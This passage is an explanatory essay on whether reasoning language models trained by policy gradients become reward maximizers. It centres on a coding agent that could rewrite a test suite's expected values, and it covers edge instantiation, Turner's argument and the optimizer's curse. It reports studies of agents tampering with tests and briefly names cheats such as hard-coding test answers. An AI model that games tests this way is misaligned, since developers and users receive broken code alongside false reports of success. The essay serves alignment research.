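# Does reasoning in context turn a reward-trained language model back into a maximizer?

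## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring actions more frequent. AI companies use this method to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on tasks that a computer can score. Alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, disagree about what kind of agent this training produces. An older view is that it produces a maximizer, an agent that looks for whatever action scores highest, however strange. Critics reply that training only strengthens actions the program has already taken and been rewarded for, so the program should not arrive at a strange solution it never tried. Language models complicate this reply because they can reason in writing before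 they act, which lets them think of an option they never tried and compare it with others.

### A coding agent and a new tool

Suppose a developer has an invoicing program that rounds some totals wrongly. Three of its forty automated tests fail. Each test is a small script that runs a piece of the program and compares its output with an expected value. The developer asks a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading files, changing them and running commands, to make the test suite pass. The agent's instructions list a tool that never appeared in its training, which can overwrite any file in the test folder. That folder was always locked before. The agent could find and fix the rounding error, or it could change three expected values to match the wrong totals, which would make all forty tests pass within a minute.

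The new tool is an *affordance*, meaning an action that the environment makes possible. Rewriting the expected values is a *loophole*, meaning an option that scores well on the stated measure but defeats its purpose. The distinction matters because the same tool has honest uses. If the developer had mistyped an expected value, editing the test would be the right repair. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) reviewed 154 hard programming problems from a public benchmark and found nine with faulty tests, which contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers.

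The *grader* is the outside process that scores the agent's output, here the script that runs the suite. In training, the grader's result becomes a number, the *reward*, which the training procedure uses to adjust the network. Once the developer puts the agent to work on real invoices, the suite still passes or fails, but normally there is no reward and the network doesn't change.

The story is close to how companies train and check coding agents. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a typical pipeline, which takes a bug that programmers have already fixed in a real project, restores the broken code, and rewards the agent if a test script passes at the end. The pipeline only accepts a script that fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. Outside training, the test suite is often the only check left, because agents write more code than any developer can review, as *SpecBench*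 (2026) points out.

Agents sometimes edit the tests, but how often depends heavily on the setting. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents write access to the tests, told them not to modify them, and altered the tests so that no honest solution could pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 found some way to pass 76% of the tasks in one set, built from real software projects. Gabor and colleagues used problems that mostly had honest solutions and saw almost no tampering. Across three commercial agents and 145 clear problems, one agent altered the test script once, though its solution was correct anyway, and deleted test files a few times, apparently to tidy up. Among newer models, rates of gaming the score ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% in a comparison by the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti.bg's press report *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

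None of these figures settles what happens in the invoicing story, because the story stipulates that the tool is new to the agent, which outsiders can rarely check. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) observed models searching a project's history and the file system for a leaked answer, and interprets this as a shortcut they learned in training environments where answers did leak. If that is right, the behaviour can be explained without clever reasoning. This explanation is weaker, and may not apply at all, when the tool never appeared in training, although a general habit of looking for leaks might still carry over.

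### Two agents in front of the same tool

A *policy* is the trained network seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The term covers very different agents. According to Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a policy may be as simple as a lookup table or may involve a lot of computation, such as a search.

The first case is a network that has learned everything by trial and error and has never been trained on English text. It receives the state of the screen as numbers and chooses among, say, twelve commands. Early in training it tried these more or less at random, and the training procedure made the ones that led to passing tests more likely. Then a thirteenth command appears, with a sentence explaining what it does. The network processes that sentence as a pattern of numbers like any other. It has never issued the command,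 so no reward has made the command more likely. It may issue the command by chance, and further training might then reinforce it, but until that happens the network has no way to detect the loophole that the command opens.

A language model comes to the same situation with different training. It was first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of human text, which includes manuals, bug reports and programmers' complaints about colleagues who silence a failing test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog essay, describes the reinforcement learning that followed as an endless series of automatically graded tasks that teach skills such as coding, and reports a suspicion that many of the tasks were malformed or impossible and mostly taught models to cheat. Even if none of the tasks had been flawed, the model would still understand the sentence about the new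 tool, because pretraining taught it what a test file is and what happens when somebody changes an expected value.

The model can also reason in writing before it answers or acts, and this text is called its *reasoning trace*. In the invoicing case, the model might write that three tests fail, that the rounding function is a likely cause, that it could use the new tool to change the tests' expected values instead, and that this would be faster. It might add that the developer presumably wants correct invoices. Researchers sometimes ask for traces of roughly this shape. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), for example, prompts the model to list candidates, check them, and stop once it has determined the answer. A prompt shows only what the researchers requested, and a model that stops at the first candidate to pass its checks is not looking for the best one.

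So the reply to the older picture covers the wordless network rather well. The network could have come to use the loophole only through a history of reward, and the loophole has none. A language model can also find the loophole through the description. Finding it is still far from choosing it, though, and the fear about maximizers has always been about what they choose.

### Why maximizers go to extremes

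*Argmax* returns the option with the highest score in a set. It is written $\arg\max_{x \in C} s(x)$, where $C$ is the set of options and $s$ is the scoring rule. If $s$ is the chance that all forty tests pass, repairing the rounding might score 0.90, because the agent could miss a case, and rewriting the expected values might score 0.99. Argmax returns the repair if $C$ contains only the repair, but adding the rewriting to $C$ makes argmax return the rewriting, even though the scoring rule hasn't changed.

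*Edge instantiation* turns this into a general warning. It is an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia in which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of the early theory of AI alignment. The article argues that for most goals anyone might write down or teach to a machine, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of solutions, where it looks to the designers like a weird instance of what they asked for, or like no instance at all. The article calls this tendency edge instantiation.

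The article's example comes from the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice. Somebody who wants about four buckets of water tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron. If the score rises with the amount of water, the agent scores higher with 4,000 buckets than with four, so it floods the workplace. The designer might then cap the score, giving 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less. An agent that maximizes its expected score can still go to extremes to make sure the cauldron is full. For example, it can raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

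The article credits the explanation to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An optimizer that pushes some features of a solution as far as they will go tends to drive every feature that the score leaves out to an extreme as well. The cauldron's score left out the state of the floor, and the test suite's score leaves out whether customers get correct invoices, except to the extent that the tests measure it. The explanation assumes that an agent can be very capable without caring what its designers meant. It also assumes that what people value is too complicated to write into the score in full. Otherwise the designers could do so, and the extreme solution would be the one they wanted.

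An obvious remedy is to forbid the bad solution. The owner of the cauldron tries this by telling the agent to move no more than 50 kilograms in total. The agent moves less than 50 kilograms to build other machines, and those machines flood the room. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern as a loop. In round $i$, the agent has goal $U_i$, and its best available option is $X_i$, which the designers dislike. They add a penalty $P_i$ that rules out $X_i$, creating a new goal $U_{i+1}$. The agent settles on something that looks acceptable, so the patch appears to have worked. But then the agent becomes more capable or gains new options, and its new optimum, $X_{i+1}$, resembles $X_i$ but differs just enough to escape the penalty.

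In the invoicing case, the obvious patch is to lock the test folder again. The most similar cheats still available would then be writing code that recognizes the tests and returns stored answers, or creating an object that reports itself equal to anything the test compares it with. When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, this stopped edits from working, but the other tricks continued. That fits the pattern but doesn't show that the model is a maximizer, because a model with several separate bad habits would also keep the rest after losing one.

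How much these problems matter for a given agent depends on how strongly it searches. Arbital's main precondition for the nearest unblocked strategy is that the agent chooses actions by their consequences or runs some other search, so that when one option is blocked, it can find a similar one that meets the same criterion. The domain must also be too rich for designers to check every option. In tic-tac-toe they can check every square and be certain that none is a disguised substitute for the centre, but nobody can do this with software, let alone with the world. Edge instantiation also depends on search, because an agent can pick an extreme option only if it can reach it, and Arbital calls the problem much less severe for agents that are not advanced.

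The people who worked on these ideas saw that the presupposition was disputable. In the discussion under the article on unblocked strategies, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design looked hopeless from the start. Yudkowsky suggested that the real disagreement was about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options. He expected that they would, and promised to edit the article to flag the assumption.

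The edge-instantiation argument can apply even when the agent as a whole is not a maximizer. Suppose an agent accepts any plan that is good enough, and flooding the room and pouring four buckets both qualify. If one stage of its thinking scores the plans and passes on only the top one, the agent may still flood the room. A language model's reasoning trace could be such a stage, even if training never installed a search anywhere else in the network.

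### The question in three parts

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods, make a sampled action more likely when it scored above average. The question is about a language model that was trained this way and reasons in writing before it acts. Does the reasoning make it choose as a maximizer would, taking an extreme solution whenever that solution scores best, even if training never rewarded it?

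*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. This definition helps divide the question into parts, because the search, the space and the objective are each in doubt for a reasoning language model.

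Behaviour alone cannot show whether the reasoning involves any search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. An agent that edits the tests might have compared options, or it might have acted on a trained reflex and produced text to go with it. A trace that lists three options and picks one looks like a search, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the listing determines the choice.

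If the model does run a search, the result depends on which options it searches over. Argmax is the same operation over every possible sequence of commands as over three ideas in a paragraph, but the sets are vastly different. The options an agent actually considers form its *candidate set*, the $C$ in the formula. In the invoicing story, the outcome depends on whether that set includes rewriting the expected values, an option that a reader of English could easily get from the tool's description. The model would have to invent stranger loopholes that no document mentions.

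The goal an agent reasons toward depends on its *scorer*, which is whatever it uses in its reasoning to rate a candidate (the $s$ in the formula). The scorer need not match the reward. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what training optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. Training rewarded the coding agent for passing tests, but in its trace the agent may rate options by whether the tests pass, whether the developer would approve, or whether the invoices come out right.

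These answers can combine in ways that neither proponents of the older picture nor its critics had in mind. An agent might list two options, rate them by whether the invoices will be correct, and choose the better one, which is to repair the rounding. That would be an argmax, but there would be nothing extreme about it. Another agent might edit the tests out of habit, without searching. To match the agent described in the literature on edge instantiation, an agent would have to search widely and rate the options it finds only by whether the test suite passes.

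## How policy-gradient training shapes a policy

Developers don't program language models to search for extreme solutions, so if a trained model runs such a search, it learned to do so from reward training or from human text. Reward training adjusts the network slightly after each action the model tries, using a one-line formula. An action's reward enters that formula only after the model has taken the action, and this is the basis of the critics' best argument against the older picture.

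### The update rule

Many of today's policy-gradient methods descend from REINFORCE, a family of rules that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out for small neural networks. In modern notation, one update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, such as the invoicing program with its three failing tests, and $a$ is the action the model took in it. The network's parameters, $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change the update makes to them. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability it gave to $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes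 as that parameter increases. $R$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

The difference $R-b$ estimates the action's *advantage*, and the sign of this estimate determines whether the action becomes more or less likely in that situation.

Williams proved that the average of many such updates points in the direction in which the policy's expected reward rises. Writing $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward,

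$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over actions that the policy itself produces. So the older picture has something right, since training does climb toward higher reward. But it climbs using only the rewards of actions it has sampled. Williams thought "non-model-based" might be a more informative name than "simple" for these algorithms, because they never build an estimate of how reward depends on behaviour. Nothing in the rule predicts what an untried action would earn.

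A coding agent's action is a long sequence of words and commands. The log probability of the whole sequence is the sum of the log probabilities of its pieces, so a single reward at the end pushes the probability of every piece in the same direction. If the tests pass, the reward strengthens a pointless earlier command along with the repair. Williams described this as spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps, and found that it made learning especially slow.

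### A loophole with a probability of one in a million

A small example shows how much the sampling matters. Suppose the agent in the invoicing case has only three actions, each with a number called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by $\pi(a) = e^{\theta_a} / \sum_{c} e^{\theta_c}$, so an action becomes more likely when its logit rises relative to the others. The honest fix has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 1, a partial fix has a probability of about 0.4 and a reward of 0.5, and the loophole, rewriting the expected values, has a probability of one in a million and a reward of 10. A real test script would hardly reward a faked pass ten times more than a real one, but the exaggeration makes the example as favorable as possible to the maximizer.

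The average reward is 0.8. For this kind of problem, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the expected push on each logit as the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, $\pi(a)\,(r(a)-\bar r)$.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Expected push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 0.6 | 1 | +0.12 |
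| Partial fix | about 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.12 |
| Loophole | 0.000001 | 10 | +0.000009 |

The loophole beats the average by 9.2 and the honest fix beats it by only 0.2, but the push on the honest fix's logit is about 13,000 times larger because the policy takes that action so much more often. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the loophole's probability falls by about 3%, even though its own logit rises slightly, because the honest fix's logit rises much more.

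These pushes are averages over every action the policy could take, weighted by probability, but a real run samples only a limited number of attempts. If the probability of the loophole stays at one in a million, there is about a 1% chance that 10,000 attempts include it at least once, since $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$. An even chance takes roughly 700,000 attempts, or more if the loophole becomes less likely as the policy learns the honest fix.

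In the other 99% of runs, no sampled reward favours the loophole. Suppose two runs use the same random draws, but the loophole's reward is 10 in one and zero in the other. If neither run samples the loophole, they finish with identical networks, so any change in the loophole's probability during training did not depend on its reward.

When a run does sample the loophole, the effect depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, a single sample raises the loophole's probability from one in a million to about 44%. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same sample makes the loophole only about 15% more likely, and it takes another 870,000 or so attempts, on average, to sample it again. PPO, a widely used successor to REINFORCE, is designed to limit how far one round of updates can move the policy, so its behavior is closer to that of the lower learning rate.

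### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, drew a much more general conclusion from this mechanism. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued against the expectation that a very capable agent trained on reward will end up pursuing reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. His example is a choice between getting the reward signal without eating pizza and eating pizza without getting the signal. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without any internal search or representation of reward.

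The argument starts from the update rule, in which the reward $R$ is a multiplier that the training program applies when it changes the parameters. The network need not receive $R$ as an input, and it isn't given $R$ as a goal. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and checking whether the usual arguments still sound convincing.

What an update strengthens then depends on what the network was doing at the time. In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is presumably processing trash, cans and distances while it works, so the updates build up habits of finding trash and carrying it to the can. Even if the robot learns, correctly, that the button causes the updates, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself, because past updates have strengthened decisions about trash and none aimed at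 getting the button pressed. Turner adds that a robot able to reason this through would have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into something that no longer puts trash away.

He accepted that the outcome is possible. He expected intelligent agents to acquire some weaker, secondary interest in reward, and he described a path to full reward optimization in which an agent already acts because it expects reward, the reward arrives, and the update strengthens that way of deciding. He claimed that anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain how the agent came to think that way in the first place.

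Turner narrowed the essay twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that came before the reward, because it isn't true in general. He now says that training makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction matters because the gradient covers every parameter that could make the action more likely, including ones that had little to do with producing it, so an update can create new computations as well as strengthen existing ones. In September 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't use a model of the environment to predict consequences. It therefore doesn't cover systems that plan.

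Some of the disagreement about the essay comes from two similar-sounding claims, that training searches for a policy with high reward and that the resulting policy seeks reward. Turner recounts a dispute with Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which, as Turner understood it, Bengio said that trained agents will maximize reward by default. A commenter suggested that Bengio might have meant only the first claim. Turner replied that Bengio had made the second claim in his slides, though he found Bengio's later clarifications inconsistent with them. REINFORCE does search for a policy with high reward, but that alone doesn't establish that the resulting policy seeks reward.

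### Do convergence theorems bring the maximizer back?

Theorists have proved that some reinforcement learning methods converge to the best possible policy. It seems that such a method must eventually find the loophole, whatever its early updates strengthen.

Turner answers with value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each state is and spreads high values back to the states that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, the value would spread until the agent set off to get it. That guarantee requires the method to cover every state and action. An AI that tried everything at least once would quickly destroy itself, so real agents won't explore that way. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply "even a little—even in spirit".

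This is too strong for the methods his essay discusses. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studies almost exactly the three-action setting, with softmax probabilities, one sampled action at a time and no separate mechanism for exploring. It proves that the policy converges on the best action with probability 1. The updates themselves keep any action's probability from shrinking faster than in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates, so the policy tries every action infinitely often. Given unlimited time, the policy in the toy example therefore converges on the loophole.

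However, a learning rule can move toward the better action on average and still settle on the worse one. Williams discusses an older two-action rule that adjusts the probabilities directly instead of through logits. It always settles on one action, and there is always some chance that it is the worse one. He compares the rule to a random walk that is biased toward one end but can still finish at the other.

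The time it takes is a bigger problem. Mei, Zhong and colleagues also constructed cases in which the policy does little better than the second-best action for a period inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. In their simulations with ten actions, where the best action started at 2% or 3%, its probability stayed low for a long time before rising. A loophole with a starting probability of one in a million could stay rare for far longer.

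Even with exact gradients, which remove the luck of sampling, the wait can be exponentially long. Mei and Osband (2026) explain why in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Bad actions lower the average reward, so a mediocre but common action stays above average and its logit grows at nearly full speed. The best action's logit also grows, but slowly, because the action's probability is low. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, ordinary policy gradient first moved toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

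In the invoicing example, the honest fix gains on the loophole as long as the partial fix is more than 36 times as common as the loophole. In an approximate solution of the equations with a learning rate of 1, the loophole's probability falls to about one in two billion before recovering, and the loophole takes over after roughly 250 million updates.

The proofs above also assume a short, fixed list of actions with a separate logit for each, whereas a language model produces its actions word by word from shared parameters. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee to one simple form of parameter sharing, but convergence could again take exponential time in the worst case. So the theorems count against the claim that policy gradients can never reach a rare extreme solution, but much less against the claim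 that a training run of ordinary length won't reach one.

The waiting time also depends on the algorithm, and researchers are trying to shorten it. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies an action's advantage by its surprisal, which measures how unlikely the action was under the policy, and uses the product to weight the update. Rare successes keep almost their full weight, rare failures get almost none, and actions the policy already favours get about half. This should help a model retain a very good repair it found by luck, but the weighting does not distinguish such a repair from a loophole. The model still has to sample either one before the weighting can reinforce it.

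### Selection for reward, and what comes along with it

Another objection is that training should produce agents that want reward, because training favours agents that earn a lot of reward and an agent that wants reward would presumably do so. This argument leaves out the mechanics of training.

Turner's first answer is that the same argument would wrongly imply that organisms aim to maximize inclusive genetic fitness, because evolution selected them for it. This fitness is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes in later generations, counting copies passed on by relatives. Humans, for example, want food, sex, status and children, but many use contraception, which a fitness maximizer would be unlikely to do. So we can't infer that something optimizes X just because it was selected for X.

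The example of evolution is enough to refute a general rule, but it is much weaker as a forecast about trained networks. Evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, so evolution only indirectly controls what a person ends up wanting. Policy-gradient updates repeatedly change the parameters that produce the behaviour. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so plans to increase it could not arise and spread. A network that already has a concept of reward could form plans around it. The analogy therefore fits the robot with the trash can reasonably well, but fits a pretrained language model less well on the point in dispute.

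Turner also gives an answer that doesn't rely on evolution. Suppose an agent in training gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants to reach the goal, since both earn the same reward.

This seems right, but only as long as reward and its companions always occur together during training. In coding they sometimes don't, because some tests are faulty, as Gabor and colleagues found. Suppose one training task in twenty has a test that only a wrong answer can pass. A habit of repairing the code then earns 0.95 on average, while a habit of doing whatever passes the tests earns 1. If the model starts out evenly split between the two, the expected updates bring the test-passing habit to 90%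 after about 130 steps at a learning rate of 1. The advantage of 0.05 is tiny compared with the loophole's 9.2, but both habits are common, so the model constantly samples both and the difference keeps affecting the updates.

Policy gradients are much better at amplifying a common behaviour with a small advantage than at finding a rare one with a huge advantage. This makes it less likely that training will find bizarre optima, but it is no reason to worry less about ordinary cheating that the model already does occasionally.

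### Models that arrive knowing about reward

In the 2022 essay, Turner considered why an agent early in training wouldn't think "if I put the trash away, I'll get reward" and then have that thought reinforced. To him, the agent seemed no more likely to think about reward than a robot working in a blue room would be to think about making the wall blue.

That reply works well for a network that begins with no concepts, but poorly for a language model, which has been pretrained on text about reinforcement learning, test scores and AI systems that pursue reward or high scores. Turner wrote in the essay that he had not yet tried to analyze how pretraining changes the starting point. In 2025 he conceded the point, writing that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would make such thoughts possible early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.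 He still thought experiments should settle the matter.

The concession follows from Turner's own claim that the most direct route to a reward optimizer is an agent that already makes decisions with reward in mind. Pretraining can supply those decisions. If a model sometimes reasons about what the grader will accept, and those attempts score above average, the update makes the whole attempt more likely, including the reasoning. Thoughts about the blue wall have no such advantage, because they don't help a model pass tests.

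The formula doesn't determine how often models think this way at the start of training, or whether doing so raises their scores. Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay favourably, briefly retracted the review, then restored it with a clarification. He maintains that reward optimization doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely. He cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tampering with unit tests as a real case, and is unsure how strategic the behaviour will become.

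### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Companies often don't train on reward alone. They add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as, partly to keep its writing sensible. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\beta$ a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The policy should then maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

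The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero while keeping the probabilities summing to 1. This makes $\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ equal to $r(a)/\beta$ plus a constant, so

$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

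The ideal policy therefore multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. In the three-action example, this policy is as follows.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Honest fix | Partial fix | Loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 99% |

When the penalty $\beta$ is halved from 1 to 0.5, the policy goes from rarely using the loophole to using it nearly all the time. The loophole becomes more likely than the honest fix once the difference in reward divided by $\beta$ exceeds the logarithm of how many times more likely the honest fix was at the start. The honest fix started out 600,000 times more likely, so that logarithm is about 13.3. The reward difference is 9, so dividing by $\beta$ gives 9 when $\beta$ is 1, which is below the threshold, and 18 when $\beta$ is 0.5, which is above it.

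The penalty discourages improbable outputs, but a large enough reward outweighs it, so the maximizer's preference for extremes remains. When $\beta$ is small compared with the rewards on offer, somebody who reasons from the ideal policy, as theorists often do because its formula is neat, should be about as worried as Yudkowsky's article on edge instantiation would make them.

The formula describes the ideal policy, but a training run has to reach it by sampling. Take $\beta = 0.5$, where the ideal policy chooses the loophole 99% of the time. A run that never samples the loophole settles near the best mixture of the other two actions, about 80% honest fix and 20% partial fix. In this simplified setting, the loophole's probability stays around 0.8 in a million, close to where it started, because the penalty keeps the policy from putting all its probability on the honest fix. A run of 10,000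 attempts will probably never sample the loophole. A run of ten million would sample it about eight times on average if nothing changed after the first, but once the loophole has been sampled, training can begin to move the policy toward the ideal one.

### What training avoids and what it only makes unlikely

Policy-gradient training avoids extreme solutions in one sense. If an action never occurs in training, the reward it would have earned, however large, does not affect the updates, so that reward cannot steer the policy toward the action. The update rule alone does not make the trained policy pick the highest-scoring action *because* it scores highest, so anyone who expects this needs to propose a further mechanism.

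The rule doesn't forbid the action either. Softmax gives every action some probability, and one in a million was an assumption chosen to suit the example. If programmers often describe a trick in the text a model learned from, the model may try it once in a hundred attempts. Then 10,000 attempts would include about a hundred uses of the trick for training to reinforce, and the model would learn it quickly. Only a low probability under the starting model protects against this, and a solution can look bizarre to its designers without being improbable.

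Shared parameters weaken the protection further. In the toy example each action has its own logit, so rewarding one action can only lower the probability of the others. In a real network, rewarding a model for hard-coding the answers to a test may also make it more likely to edit the test, even if it never sampled that action in training, because both involve attending to the test instead of the program. Rewarding thousands of careful repairs could equally make it less likely to edit the test. Both effects come from generalization, and the update rule doesn't determine which is larger.

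The new tool in the invoicing story is an extreme case because the agent never used it in training, so training never rewarded or penalized its misuse. Whether the agent uses it to repair a mistyped value, uses it to fake a pass, or ignores it depends on how the trained network responds to a description of a tool it has never used.

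## Maximizing over all plans and choosing among a few

A coding agent that has just read about the file-overwriting tool might think of three ways to make the tests pass, rate them and choose the best. This is an argmax over three options instead of all possible ones. Alignment researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some think an agent that weighs only a few plans avoids a maximizer's worst behavior. Others think a short list of plans is no safer than the process that generates it.

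### Five ways to choose

A way of choosing combines a candidate set, a scorer and a *stopping rule*, which determines when the agent stops looking and which candidate it picks. Every row of the table below could use the same scorer, such as the estimated chance that all forty tests pass.

| Procedure | Candidate set | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax over all plans | Every sequence of actions open to the agent | Rate everything, take the top score |
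| Best of $n$ | $n$ samples from some proposer, such as a language model that answers the same request $n$ times | Rate all $n$, take the top score |
| Argmax over named options | The options listed in a prompt | Rate the list, take the top score |
| Satisficing | Options in the order they come up | Take the first one above a threshold |
| Quantilization | Everything a chosen base distribution might produce | Draw at random from the top-scoring fraction |

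No real agent can run an argmax over all plans. With twelve commands available at each of fifty steps, there are about $10^{54}$ sequences to rate. Theorists use the argmax as an idealization of a very capable planner. The warnings about edge instantiation apply fully to it, because the set of all plans includes every extreme one.

When the options come from a prompt, the person who wrote the prompt has chosen the candidates. If the developer asks whether to repair the rounding function or restore last month's version, argmax returns one of two honest answers, even if the scorer would have rated rewriting the tests higher. This protection ends once the agent adds options of its own, because rewriting the tests could be one of them.

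*Satisficing* means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and the agent scores the repair 0.90 and the rewriting 0.99, as before. Both clear the threshold, so a satisficer accepts whichever it thinks of first, while a maximizer that considered both would choose the rewriting for its higher score. Turner doubts that satisficing makes a very capable agent safe, because a random plan that clears a high threshold might still tend to be dangerous.

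### The optimizer's curse

Picking the option with the highest score tends to favour options that the scorer overrated, even when its scores are right on average. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any given score. The best of three scores averages about 1.2, so the winning plan is worth about 0.6 on average and its score is too high by the same amount. With 1,000 plans, the best score averages about 4.6, and both the winner's value and the overestimate rise to about 2.3.

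More search thus makes the winning plan both better and more overrated. A chooser who takes its score at face value will be disappointed, but would have done worse by considering fewer plans. Halving every score avoids the disappointment by giving the correct expectation, and the same plan wins because halving doesn't change the order.

This reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a value near 5 and an error near 5, because one deviation of 10 is far less likely than two of 5. If the errors instead follow Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of *heavy tails*, the chance of an error above $t$ falls only about as fast as $1/t^3$. About one plan in a thousand then has an error above 10, while only about one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5, so nearly every plan with an extremely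 high score is a mediocre plan with a very large error.

The table gives the average true value of the top-scoring plan in both cases.

| Candidates | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.03 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the gain from searching more plans rises at first and then disappears. The highest-scoring of a million plans is hardly better than one picked at random, although its score averages around 140. The heavy-tailed errors also have a larger variance than the normal ones, but that doesn't explain the lost gain, because normal errors with the same variance would still leave the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans with a true value of about 1.6.

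An agent that knew how its errors were distributed would pass over the plans with the top scores. In the heavy-tailed case, plans that score about 3.5 have the highest expected true value, about 1, whereas the top score among 1,000 plans is typically above 10. So the loss comes from trusting the scorer completely. A cautious agent could keep much of the benefit of a wide search, but it would need a good model of its own errors. Arbital warns that if this model has large flaws, a search over a wide space will tend to find those too.

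### Limits on how far selection can go

Best-of-$n$ selection can also be described by how far it moves the agent from its proposer, without any assumption about errors. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which also appeared in the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let $u$ be the fraction of the proposer's outputs that score below a given output. Without selection, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1, and the divergence between the two is

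$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0.43 nats for three samples and 5.9 nats for 1,000, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence grows slowly because each additional sample is less likely than the last to beat the current best.

The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. When ties occur, the formula is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compared it with the exact divergence for proposers with between 10 and 10,000 equally likely outputs. The two were close when $n$ was much smaller than the number of outputs, but for larger $n$ the exact value levelled off while the formula kept rising. With ten equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence can't exceed $\log 10$, about 2.3 nats, however many samples the agent draws. A language model that writes whole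 programs has so many possible outputs that the formula should usually be close.

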